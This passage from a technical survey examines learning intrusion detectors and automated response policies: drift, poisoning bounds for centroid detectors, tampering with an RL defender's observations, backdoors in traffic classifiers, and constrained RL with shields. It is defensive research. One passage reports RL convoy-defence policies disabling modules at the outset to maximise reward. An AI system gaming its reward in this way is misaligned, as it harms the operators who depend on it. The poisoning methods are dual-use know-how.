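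Isolation also removes the evidence of whether isolation was needed. Suppose the policy isolates ten laptops, of which one is compromised, and none of the ten then attacks another machine. If the policy's reward treats the absence of further alerts as success, it records ten successes, as it would if all ten had been compromised, so the policy cannot learn that nine isolations were unnecessary. The Swedish team had a similar problem in practice when its first blocking action also cut suspicious hosts off from the monitoring system. An analyst can supply the missing evidence by examining isolated machines and recording what was found, which is slow but gives the policy accurate feedback.

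Retraining the detector also changes what the policy's inputs mean, so the West Point playbook, for example, would need retraining too. A partial solution is to give the policy a rank, such as "higher than 99.9% of recent normal events", instead of a raw score, because a rank means roughly the same thing under any detector. But two detectors can put different events in the top 0.1%, so the likelihood ratios used to form a belief still need checking after each retraining.

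*Cutting the Fuse* proposes feeding results from attack blocking back into a detector by retraining it on disguised attacks that it missed. The retraining uses two versions of each attack, one with the full disguise and one without the parts that helped to hide it. An analyst checks this material before retraining, partly to avoid adding false alarms. The paper describes the loop as preliminary.

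### A detector that accepts less every day

A detector can also get worse if it is retrained only on traffic it has accepted. Suppose it accepts the traffic with the lowest 99% of anomaly scores and rejects the rest. Each night, software refits it on the traffic it accepted that day, leaving out the rejected traffic because it might contain attacks.

On the first day the detector is still learning and accepts everything. After the first refit it accepts 99% of normal traffic. The second refit uses only that 99% and again cuts off the highest 1%, which leaves 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. After k refits, the accepted share of normal traffic is

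0.99ᵏ

which is about 74% after 30 refits and under 3% after a year. If the forty-laptop firm records a million harmless events a day, false alerts rise from 10,000 a day to about 260,000 in a month, although nothing about the network has changed. A stricter threshold only slows the process. With a 99.9% quantile, the accepted share after 30 refits is still 97%, but the false-alarm rate has risen from 0.1% to 3%.

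The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Normal traffic stays the same and contains no attacks.
- Each day has enough events to estimate the quantile accurately.
- Refitting moves the threshold but doesn't change how the detector ranks events.
- The detector keeps no data from earlier days.

The third is probably optimistic, because a profile refitted without unusual events will tend to score those events even higher. Keeping several weeks of accepted traffic would slow the decline but not stop it. A response policy could speed it up, since an isolated host produces none of its normal traffic.

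The remedy is to put harmless rejected traffic back into the training data. If the firm refits on all normal traffic, accepted or not, the share the detector accepts stays at 99%. Nobody can review 10,000 rejected events a day, but an analyst could check a random 200 and count each harmless one 50 times in the refit. The sample has to be random because if the analyst reviews only the events that look easiest to clear, the detector will keep rejecting the others.

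*Kairos* (2023) tested this remedy on a small scale with a detector based on provenance graphs. After administrators identified the detector's false alarms from one day, the researchers retrained it on the data that had triggered them. On data recorded two days later, the retrained version raised six alarms, all correct, while the original raised the same six and two false ones. These are too few alarms to show much, and the researchers left a full evaluation to later work. They also warned that an attacker could exploit retraining, because nobody can guarantee that live data is free of attacks.

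### Adapting with few labels

*Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) examines how to update a detector when an analyst can label only 25 to 30 packets at a time. An attacking program learned to alter malicious packets, for example by changing their time-to-live value, so that a supervised classifier would accept them. A defending program, trained by reinforcement learning, chose among four ways of updating the classifier. The two took turns over 120 batches of data.

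| Update method | How it works | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active learning | Ask for labels on the packets the classifier is least sure about | 0.22 |
| Online learning | Ask for labels on a random selection | 0.15 |
| Continual learning | Combine packets the classifier is sure about with ones it is not | −1.47 |
| Pseudo-labelling | Treat the classifier's own confident verdicts as true labels | −4.66 |

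Random selection did almost as well as active learning, and the researchers recommend it to organisations that are short of time. Pseudo-labelling did worst by far. Like the nightly refit, it trains the model on its own decisions, so the training provides no way to detect the model's mistakes.

The best version of the defender raised accuracy from 62–65% to 92% after two or three updates. How well it then withstood the attacker's next attempt depended on the dataset. Adaptation clearly helped on CICIDS2017, where one attacker cut accuracy from 97.1% to 64.5% before the defender adapted, and a new attack cut it from 91.9% to 78.5% afterwards. On a newer dataset of household devices, the same kind of attacker cut balanced accuracy (the average over attack and harmless traffic) from 97.6% to 68.5% before adaptation, and from 86.1% to 68.0% afterwards. The second drop was smaller only because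 the updated classifier was less accurate when not under attack.

Gupta and colleagues also used a few well-chosen labels, and added artificial examples of rare attacks. F1 on the 2018 dataset rose from 0.60 to 0.86, but F1 for infiltration, the attack most like a real intrusion, rose from almost zero to only 0.30.

Both studies used a classifier as the detector, and the learned program in *Adapting Under Fire* chose how to retrain that classifier, not how to respond to an intruder. Neither study therefore tests how a response policy is affected when the detector it relies on changes.

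### Revising a model that may be wrong

A defender can also keep a model of the network and revise that, instead of adjusting its policy by trial and error. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, call their version Conjectural Online Learning. The defender starts with a set of candidate models, which may differ in, say, the number of clients on the network or how far ahead the attacker plans. It gives each candidate a probability and repeats four steps:

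1. Observe the latest alerts.
2. Raise the probability of the candidates that predicted them well and lower the others, using Bayes' theorem.
3. Draw one candidate at random according to these probabilities.
4. Look a few steps ahead in that model, choose the best action as if the model were true, and carry it out.

The researchers proved that the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that fit best, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true model's predictions and their own. The detection delay in CUSUM depends on the same quantity. The proof holds even if every candidate is wrong, a realistic case that work in this field rarely covers.

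But the best-fitting candidate can still be badly wrong. Suppose alerts occur in 6% of steps on a clean laptop, and the defender considers only two possible rates, 2% and 10%. The divergence is 0.027 nats per step for 2% and 0.010 for 10%, so the defender settles on 10%. After 1,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about eight hours, the odds in favour of 10% will typically be around 15 million to one, so the defender is almost certain of a false model, as the theorem predicts.

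For the candidates that describe the network, the guarantee also requires the true parameters to stay fixed. In one of the simulations, the number of clients changed at every step and the probabilities did not settle. Long periods of stability can also make the defender slower to adapt when conditions change. If the alert rate in the example then fell to 2%, the defender would need about 320 more steps just to return to even odds, and more if it had spent longer accumulating evidence for 10%.

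The theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender's behaviour settles down either. Hammar and colleagues show only that if both players' strategies and the defender's beliefs converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds as well as it can to its own best-fitting model. They may never converge. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), which introduced the concept, makes this point about games in general, and *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (2024), a companion paper, leaves the question of convergence to future work. There is also no bound on how long learning takes, and an equilibrium isn't necessarily safe for the firm.

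The experiments gave better results than the theory guarantees. In simulations based on a network of 64 servers, the defender identified the right one of two candidates within 5 steps in one case and 18 in another. Its costs were much steadier than those of a reinforcement learning method, under which attacker and defender kept switching between responses to each other. Computing time grew with the number of candidates, from about 7 minutes for two types of attacker to more than three hours for four types combined with 192 possible networks.

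The researchers ran one test on a digital twin, in which the pattern of alerts changed after 50 steps. The defender adapted and was among the best at both blocking the attacker and leaving clients alone, while each of the two fixed rules did well at only one. But the defender had just two candidate models, which were the true patterns from before and after the change. The only test on real software therefore didn't try the method with a wrong model, the situation it was designed for. The detector was again Snort, which did not learn.

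*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) also looks ahead in a model to adapt a policy trained offline. The defender can adjust its actions to network changes without retraining, provided that someone updates the model after major ones. A firm with an accurate inventory of its machines could update the model for a new server, but would struggle to do so for a change in how its employees work.

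### When to update each layer

Engineers can update the detector and the policy at the same time, take turns, update one more often than the other, or deploy updates only after they have passed tests elsewhere. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) offers a partial precedent for the third option. It trains an autoencoder and copies it. The original is updated whenever the data drifts, while the copy is not updated in this way and is used to recognise new kinds of data. The fourth option resembles the CSLE loop, in which Hammar tested policies on a digital twin.

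| Schedule | Advantage | Risk | Closest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at once | Reacts fastest | Each layer adapts to a moving target, and a fault is hard to trace | Hammar and colleagues updated a model and a policy at every step, with a fixed detector |
| In turn | The cause of any change is clear | One layer is always somewhat out of date | Rivas and colleagues alternated an attacker and a detector |
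| At different speeds | The slower layer gets steadier inputs | The slower layer may lag behind the network | *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* did this within a detector, with no response policy |
| After offline tests | Most failures happen where they do no harm | Slow, and the copy may differ from the real network | Hammar tested policies this way, but not retrained detectors |

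No one seems to have compared these schedules in a defender whose detector and response policy both learn, so any ranking is based on reasoning rather than experiment. Updating both at once looks like the worst choice for a small firm, because if false isolations double overnight, nobody can tell which update to undo. Updating at different speeds seems sensible because the layers need different amounts of data. A detector gets a million new events a day, while a policy may get a handful of real intrusions a year, too few to justify frequent changes.

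The firm can combine offline tests with any of the other schedules. One inexpensive test is to run the updated defender silently next to the old one for a week and have an analyst examine every case where it would have acted differently. This will reveal a detector that suddenly rejects a quarter of normal traffic, but not the loops between the detector and the policy, because the new policy's actions never reach the network. To test for those loops, the firm needs a copy of the network where the policy can act and the detector can retrain on the results over many rounds of updates. The firm should also keep the old detector and policy as a pair, so that it can restore both if the new ones perform badly.

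## How an attacker can manipulate a defender that learns

A defender that keeps learning takes its training data from everyone who uses the network, including intruders. Intruders may want to make an attack look normal to the detector, teach the response policy bad responses, or provoke the defender into disrupting its own network. They rarely need access to stored data to do this. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) points out that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new data, for example through honeypots that collect malware for training.

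### How far an attacker can move a centroid

The clearest results concern centroid detection, which accepts any point within a radius r of the average of past points. Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can move that average so that the detector eventually accepts an attack it would have rejected. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add new points but not change old ones. A new point affects the average only if the detector accepts it. Assuming this much knowledge is normal in security research and fairly realistic here, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can train much the same detector.

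The displacement D measures the attacker's progress in radii:

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ is the centre after i injected points, and a is the unit vector pointing from c₀ towards the attack. The detector rejects any point more than r from its current centre, so no injected point can move the centre further than one on the edge of the accepted region.

Suppose the detector starts with n points and never forgets any. The first injected point then has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the average, the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. Each moves the centre by at most its weight times r, so

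D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A detector with a fixed window keeps only n points' worth of data. Every new point has the same weight, 1/n, and the strongest attack gives

D = i/n

This holds exactly if each new point replaces a copy of the current average, and on average if it replaces a random old point. Dropping the oldest point is no safer. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate when each new point replaced the old point nearest to it, even though this rule might seem to preserve more of the original data. The centre moved faster when the data had many features.

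The table gives the number of injected points needed when n is 1,000.

| Displacement (radii) | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory forces an attacker to inject a very large number of points to move the detector's average far, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes. If the accountant's job changes after a year of hourly records, the average will take another year to move halfway to her new routine. With a 14-day window, it takes a week. The update rule treats her new habits and an attacker's injected points in the same way, so a window short enough to adapt to her new routine also makes it easier for an attacker to move the average.

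### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Both formulas assume that every new point comes from the attacker. On a working network, harmless points keep arriving and pull the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share v of the new data, each new point changes D on average by

[v − (1 − v)D] / n

If an attacker controls a fraction v of the data, the push on the centre stays constant at v, while the pull from harmless data, (1 − v)D, grows with the centre's displacement D, measured in radii. The two balance at D = v/(1 − v), and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre about 0.05 radii, and one with 50% can move it a full radius. A longer window slows the attack but does not change the limit.

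The proof assumes that harmless points are independent, lie within one radius of the original centre, and have an average that stays at that centre, so it excludes ordinary drift. It also assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption artificial and replace it with a limit α on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the software restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. For harmless data spread symmetrically around the centre, the expected displacement is then at most

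[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

which is 0.058 for v = 5% and α = 0.5%, hardly worse than before.

How far an attacker can move a profile depends on their share of the data behind it. If the forty-laptop firm keeps a separate profile for each host, an intruder on the accountant's laptop might produce half of the records behind that laptop's profile, enough to move it by a full radius. If all 43 hosts contribute equally to one shared profile, the laptop supplies 2.3% of the data and the intruder can move the profile by at most 0.024 radii. But a shared profile has to cover both the accountant's laptop and the backup server, so its radius is much larger and it misses more attacks.

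### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They had adjusted the attacks to resemble ordinary requests in everything except the malicious content.

In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector with a window of 250 points. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the points, or about 88, before the detector accepted the attack. The detector's centre moved at about half the rate given by the i/n formula, partly because the injected data had to form valid web requests.

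These attacks needed few points because they started close to the edge of the accepted region, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. Unlimited memory removes the detector's ability to adapt and gives almost no protection at such short distances. With 1,000 points, it raises the number of injected points needed for a displacement of 0.18 from 180 to 197.

Limiting the attacker's share of traffic worked much better. According to the formula, the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

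This supports the theory well, though the harmless requests all came from one fixed collection, so they could not change over time. Supplying 5% of the traffic to a popular website would be expensive and easy to notice, but on an internal server that gets a few hundred requests a day, an attacker would need to send only a dozen or so.

### Misleading a response policy during training

An attacker can also attack the response policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five possible targets in a reinforcement learning system: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Network defence researchers have mostly studied false observations.

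*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) found that two kinds of poisoning could make a policy choose worse actions, so that an intruder took over a much larger part of the network. The attacker in that study could see the whole network. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) followed it up with a more limited attacker in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*.

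In an emulated network of 100 machines, an intruder spreads from a few compromised machines towards a critical server. At each step, the defender's policy can isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere or wait. It receives one reading per machine, compromised or clean, and one per link. Without interference, the best policies protected the server and preserved 92 machines when the intruder knew about a third of the network's machines, and 82 when it knew about half.

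The attacker then falsified a few readings while the policy was training. At each step, he could make up to two clean machines look compromised and up to two compromised machines look clean. Even in the strongest version of the attack, he could do this to only ten particular machines. He chose the false readings that made the best action look worst according to his own model, which he had trained on the part of the network he knew. One of the two policies he attacked used a different algorithm from his model, and the attack still worked, so keeping the defender's algorithm secret would give little protection. In the strongest version, policies trained on the false readings lost the critical server in almost every run.

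Han and colleagues try to reverse the tampering. For each training record, their software searches all the machines for the readings that, if reversed, would most improve the apparent value of the policy's preferred action, and reverses them. This reduced the share of runs in which the defender lost the critical server to under 30% on average, even when the defender guessed the number of false readings wrongly. When there was no attack, the correction usually did no harm, and in the remaining cases the policy preserved one machine fewer.

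Losing the server in more than a quarter of runs is still a poor result, and the search slowed training considerably. The correction also uses the policy's own estimates to decide which readings are false, so it probably works best when the policy is already roughly right.

### Why chosen errors are worse than random ones

Han and colleagues did not study detection itself. They assumed that the detector finds 90% of compromised machines, and they remark that any rate above about 75% made no obvious difference. But errors chosen by an attacker have very different effects from random ones, so a policy that tolerates a detector missing a quarter of compromised machines can still fail because of four false readings.

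Suppose an intruder controls ten machines, and one of them is his only route to the critical server. If the detector misses each machine independently 10% of the time, the policy lacks the reading for that machine in one step out of ten, and in three successive steps only once in 1,000. An attacker who can choose the detector's errors hides that machine every time. Random errors are unrelated to which action is best, so over thousands of training episodes they mostly add noise to the estimated value of every action, whereas an attacker's chosen errors lower the estimated value of the best action each time, and further training reinforces the mistake.

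The remark about 75% therefore applies only if the detector's errors are close to random. They may not be, even if no attacker manipulates the detector, as the unmonitored host in the Swedish test showed. The remark also concerns missed compromises, not false alarms.

### Shaping observations by acting on the network

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, criticise studies in which the attacker edits observations or rewards directly. On a real network, the attacker would have to tamper with logs and traffic, which ordinary measures such as encryption can prevent. They add that an attacker able to do this would be unlikely to start by manipulating the policy.

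I'd put less weight on encryption than they do.

 

Encryption protects a log on its way to the monitoring system, but an intruder with administrator's rights on a laptop can change what the laptop reports. He can therefore hide machines he already controls, but it is harder to make a clean machine look compromised by editing its logs.

An attacker can manipulate a defender's learned policy without editing any records. If the policy's inputs are counts of logins, file copies and failed requests, an intruder changes those counts whenever he logs in, copies a file or sends a bad request from a machine he controls. The resulting records are genuine, so no check on the integrity of the logs will find a fault. He can use this to make the policy worse in general or to induce a particular response.

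Molina-Markham and colleagues illustrated the danger on a network of ten machines where an intruder tries to steal a sensitive file. The defender's policy could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. Against an intruder who used only known methods, the best training set-up produced a policy that let him steal a fake file from the decoy network. When the intruder also performed actions resembling those of ordinary users, the same set-up failed to produce a suitable policy, and he got the real file most of the time.

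The test shows that such behaviour can ruin training, but it does not show that an intruder can make a policy choose a response the intruder picked in advance. The researchers describe how an intruder might work out which actions would produce a desired observation, but they leave a full investigation to later work.

A defender that keeps a belief for each host has a similar weakness. Take the alert that occurs in 10% of steps on a compromised laptop and 2% on a clean one. An intruder could cause the same alert on laptops the firm believes are clean, until it occurs in 10% of their steps too. Once the firm recalibrates on this data, the alert no longer changes the defender's belief.

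### Poisoned replay buffers

A replay buffer stores old examples that a detector relearns at each update so that it does not forget them. An attacker who tampers with this small store can have a lasting effect on the detector. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, on a supervised classifier that learned the traffic in CICIDS2017 in four stages. Their attacker could rewrite the stored examples but had no access to the model.

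Giving every stored example a wrong label reduced accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The "1% budget" in the paper's abstract refers to the size of the buffer, which held 1% of each class's training data, but the attack corrupted the whole buffer.

The collapse probably overstates the danger on a real network. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage of this test, so the classifier then depended on the buffer to retain examples of it. A classifier with no buffer did equally badly, with an accuracy of 0.0052, but it reached 0.77 when harmless traffic appeared in every stage, as it would on a firm's network. Ariffin and colleagues did not test the attack with harmless traffic in every stage.

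The researchers also planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model classify any traffic carrying it as harmless while it handles other traffic normally. The pattern was in the timing of packets, which an attacker can control. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, so an operator watching that figure would have noticed little. In six of nine measurements, between 95% and 100% of attack traffic with the pattern passed as harmless. The other three came out above 100%, which is impossible, because the researchers estimated the rate from changes in the number of errors.

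An unsupervised detector has no labels to falsify, but it can also have a store of data for retraining. If the firm keeps records of past maintenance jobs for this purpose, an intruder with write access to them could add records of his own activity.

### Backdoors from very little data

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in another supervised classifier by altering its training data. They report that altering 0.001% of the data, or ten records in a million, is enough. Pruning is a repair that removes the parts of the neural network most active when the backdoor's trigger pattern is present, then retrains the rest on clean data.

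| Training data altered | Attacks that passed | After pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

For this kind of attack, a poisoning rate of 0.001% produced only a weak backdoor, and a reliable one required five times that rate. Some combinations of altered features worked almost every time, even at the lowest rates tested. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

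By comparison, an attacker who supplies 0.001% of a centroid detector's data can move its centre by only about 0.00001 radii. Unlike an average, a large neural network can learn a rare pattern without changing its behaviour elsewhere. An autoencoder is also a flexible neural network, and if it learns from all the traffic it accepts, it in effect labels that traffic harmless. It may therefore be vulnerable to backdoors too, but neither of these 2026 studies tested an unsupervised detector.

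### Provoking the defender into disrupting its own network

An intruder may be able to disrupt a firm without attacking its servers. If the intruder can make the file server look compromised, the response policy may isolate it. This can work even if the anomaly detector and the response policy have both stopped learning, because it exploits what the policy already does.

No one seems to have published a test in which an attacker deliberately provokes a learned policy in this way. The nearest evidence is from the Swedish test, where the exploring attacker provoked disruptive responses merely by scanning machines it could not take over. An attacker who tried to provoke them could presumably do so more effectively.

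Under that test's scoring, provoking the defender into shutting down three employees' machines for the full two hours would do more harm, through lost work, than the focused attack did when nobody defended the network. This tactic could be attractive because the attacker needs only to generate some suspicious traffic.

One partial defence is to count suspicious traffic against the machine that sent it instead of the one that received it. The defender would then tend to isolate the intruder's own machine, unless the intruder can disguise the traffic's source. A shield can also limit how many machines the policy takes offline at once.

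### Limiting influence and using robust statistics

Given the v/(1 − v) formula, an obvious defence against poisoning is to cap the share of training data that any one source can supply. If each of the firm's 43 hosts has equal weight, an intruder would need to control seven of them to move a shared centroid by more than 0.18 radii. The cap is useful against an intruder on one laptop, but much less useful once he has an administrator's password. It is also weaker on a public website, where one attacker can pose as many visitors.

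F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a similar defence for a shared model of which programs normally start which others. One computer can shift the thresholds by reporting many unrelated rare events, so that the attacker's own rare event no longer stands out. The paper proposes discarding suspicious contributions, or normalising or trimming each computer's contribution before combining them.

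Robust statistics, such as the median, limit the influence of extreme values, including those an attacker supplies. Suppose a feature of normal traffic follows a bell curve and the detector accepts values up to three standard deviations from its centre. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can eventually move the mean by about 0.16 standard deviations, but the median by only 0.07, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side, not how far away they are.

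In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to a detector based on PCA, which learns the main directions in which normal traffic varies. An attacker can tilt those directions by adding erratic traffic, and having the detector keep more of them does not help. Replacing ordinary PCA with a robust version made the detector resist the poisoning and kept its false-alarm rate much lower under attack. In the water-plant study, ordinary PCA had lost very little accuracy when its training data contained attacks, but nobody had chosen those readings to mislead it. A detector that copes well with accidental contamination may still need protection from deliberate poisoning.

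Robust methods also adapt more slowly. If new backup software doubles the night-time traffic, the mean of a 14-day window starts moving the next day, but the median barely moves until about half the window is new data.

### Comparing with trusted data

A firm can keep some data that it has good reason to believe is clean and compare the current detector with one trained on that data. Spelter and colleagues did this to find the features that carried their backdoors. They altered each feature in turn and compared how the two models responded. In the three cases they describe, the tampered feature ranked first twice and second once. Testing the suspect model alone was much less informative, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In one case the tampered feature ranked only 21st without the comparison.

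Trusted data has to come from a time when no intruder was present, which is hard to establish, and it becomes outdated as the network changes. If the firm replaces it every month with recent data, an attacker can shift the profile gradually. For example, if the firm tolerates a shift of 0.05 radii each month and then adopts the new profile as its reference, an attacker with a large enough share of the data could move the profile 0.6 radii in a year without failing a check. Keeping the original reference as well would reveal the total movement, but an analyst would still have to decide how much of it was legitimate.

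Another approach is to train on simulated poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tried this in *Online AutoML* with five supervised classifiers that learn continuously from household-device traffic. When they changed the labels of all the training data, the defence raised one classifier's F1 from 0.049 to 0.904 but did not improve two others. With no poisoning, it cut the accuracy of four of the five, in one case from 0.942 to 0.058. The comparison is weak, since several of the undefended classifiers scored exactly what a model would get by giving every record the most common label. Still, a defence that can reduce accuracy this much when there is no attack is a bad choice for a firm that is rarely attacked.

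### Stopping updates when alarms surge

When an attacker shifts a detector's profile of normal traffic towards an attack, some harmless traffic on the opposite side falls outside the profile, so successful poisoning tends to raise the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose holding back new training data, perhaps for a day, and using it only if the false-alarm rate stays below a limit. Their detector's false-alarm rate was normally 0.1%, and they found a limit of 0.5% high enough to avoid stopping updates needlessly.

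An attacker can exploit this safeguard if the firm simply counts live alerts. The forty-laptop firm usually gets 1,000 false alerts a day, and about 4,000 more would take it past the 0.5% limit. A single machine could trigger that many by producing one odd event every 22 seconds. Updates would then stop, and if the attacker kept this up, the detector would slowly go out of date. It would raise more false alarms about normal activity, and analysts would have more alerts to ignore. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send junk data until the operator turns a detector off, but they did not study this kind of attack.

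An attacker may also be able to exploit automatic resets. Some systems discard an old model when they detect drift, and Nwokoye and colleagues warn that poisoning may cause false drift alarms and premature resets. With one of their classifiers, a drift check raised no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong. With another, it raised 13 in both cases, so the effect is not consistent. A reset during poisoning would make the detector relearn what is normal from data the attacker partly supplied.

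The firm can make the safeguard harder to exploit by measuring false alarms on a fixed set of clean records, as Kloft and Laskov did in their experiments. Junk traffic can then stop the updates only if the detector has first learned from it. But clean records also become outdated. If new accounting software changes how the whole office works, a detector that has correctly learned the new routine may reject many of the old records, and the safeguard will stop updates when the firm needs them. The last good detector can keep running while an analyst examines the data held back, so the firm will need someone available to do this whenever false alarms reach the limit.

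## Preventing harmful responses

An automated defender can harm the network it protects even when no attacker has manipulated it, because most responses interrupt somebody's work. Engineers can limit this harm by constraining what the policy learns, blocking some of its actions, or requiring human approval before it acts. Each method has gaps, and the most serious is that the defender can rarely identify compromised machines with certainty.

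### When the response does more harm than the intrusion

Suppose an employee at the forty-laptop firm installs a free program that displays advertisements and keeps querying the password server. Cleaning the laptop would take an hour. In response to the alerts, the policy wrongly isolates the password server at nine in the morning, so forty people cannot log in until noon and the firm loses 120 hours of work. In the Swedish cyber-range test, every automated defender that acted against the focused attacker lost more points through its own responses than it would have lost to the attack by doing nothing.

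A response can also destroy evidence. Wiping a laptop removes the attacker's tools along with the files that would show how the attacker got in and which passwords were stolen. Shutting it down erases its working memory, the only place some malware exists. Without this evidence, the firm may restore a clean laptop but leave the attacker with a working administrator password. Isolating the laptop from the network preserves both disk and memory, so it is usually the better first step.

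Faulty security software can do widespread damage because it runs with high privileges on many machines. On 19 July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A learned policy did not cause the outage, but one with authority over every host in a firm could make the same mistake on all of them at once.

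*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the British edition of the joint CSET and Turing Institute report, warns that a defender could overreact to an imagined threat and leave a dispute over who was at fault and how to assess the damages.

### The emergency brake

Some rare events look highly anomalous but must not be blocked. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, by Cheah, Stone and colleagues, gives the example of a vehicle's emergency-brake signal, which is always an anomaly but may not be malicious.

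Suppose a lorry receives a genuine emergency-brake message once in 1,000 hours of driving and a forged one once in 100,000 hours. The detector gives both the same very high anomaly score. Of every 101 such messages, 100 are genuine, so a policy that blocks them all prevents one unnecessary stop but disables the brakes in 100 emergencies. More training data would not help much, because emergency braking will always be rare. The policy needs other evidence, such as whether the distance sensor shows an obstacle, and it should let the message through if that evidence is missing.

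When a disk fails and an administrator restores an office file server from a backup, thousands of files change at once, much as they do in a ransomware attack. A response policy that stops the restore harms a firm that is already dealing with a disk failure.

Cheah and colleagues built a simulated convoy of military vehicles and trained several small policies to protect the modules inside each vehicle. They warn that security measures can interfere with safety, for example by filtering out messages that control the engine. In their earlier work, one attack used false fire alarms to delay the convoy. One possible defence was to block all fire alarms, including real ones.

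In the main test, an attacker sent false GPS messages to divert the convoy. The policies often succeeded, but when the attack came from one of the GPS modules, the policy isolated a distance sensor instead. That run scored zero, which means the vehicle never arrived.

The policies also learned to disable modules at the very start, before any attack. This was a sensible way to earn reward, since the reward depended only on whether the vehicles arrived, were on time and still had their cargo, with no separate penalty for disabling a module. The researchers changed the training data and gave the policies more information, and they plan to add a measure of system availability to the reward.

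### Trial and error on a live network

A policy will necessarily try some unsafe actions while it is learning (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

A policy that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so if 1% of them are random, it takes about 29 random actions a day. Suppose the policy at the forty-laptop firm can inspect, isolate or restore any of the 43 hosts, or wait, which gives it 130 possible actions. About 19 of the 29 random actions will then isolate or restore a host, and on average more than one of those 19 will target a server.

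The firm would learn little in return. The policy would randomly choose each of the 130 actions only once every four or five days, almost always when there is no intrusion. During a four-hour intrusion, it would take about five random actions, most of them on the wrong hosts. Learning which response works this way would take many intrusions, and a small firm may have only a handful a year.

The firm could restrict random choices on the live network to harmless actions, such as inspecting a host, and do the rest of the experimenting in a simulator or a digital twin.

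### Limiting the average harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on harm to the ordinary MDP. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] while keeping E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. For the forty-laptop firm, c might be the number of hosts that the defender is keeping offline.

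The usual way to train such a policy, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, is to give the cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to train on the reward r − λc. The software then adjusts the price:

λ ← λ + α(C − d)

C is the policy's current average cost, α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is one host-hour offline per day, the policy currently averages three, λ is 2 and α is 0.1. λ then rises to 2.2 and keeps rising until the average falls to the limit. The firm can therefore state a limit in hours and let training find the penalty, instead of guessing how many points an isolation should lose.

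The weakness is that the limit applies to an average. One policy might isolate a single laptop for an hour every day. Another might do nothing for 429 days and then take all 43 hosts offline for ten hours. Both average one host-hour a day (ignoring the discount), so both stay within the limit, but the second could put the firm out of business.

The best policy under such a constraint may also have to choose actions at random. If isolating the password server after every ambiguous alert would cause four times the permitted downtime, the policy can isolate it after a random quarter of those alerts. A manager would find it hard to explain this randomness to staff.

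One improvement is to limit conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of days, the first policy averages one host-hour and the second averages 100, so a limit of ten would rule out the second. A stricter alternative is a constraint that must hold at every step, such as "never more than three hosts offline". Kushwaha and colleagues note that such constraints are hard to learn and that engineers often enforce them with a separate filter.

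### How a shield works

A shield is a filter of this kind. It also blocks actions that seem harmless now but would let an attacker break the rule later. Engineers build one in five steps:

1. Write the rule, for example "at most one of the three servers may be offline".
2. List every possible state of the network, including whose turn it is to act, and mark those that break the rule.
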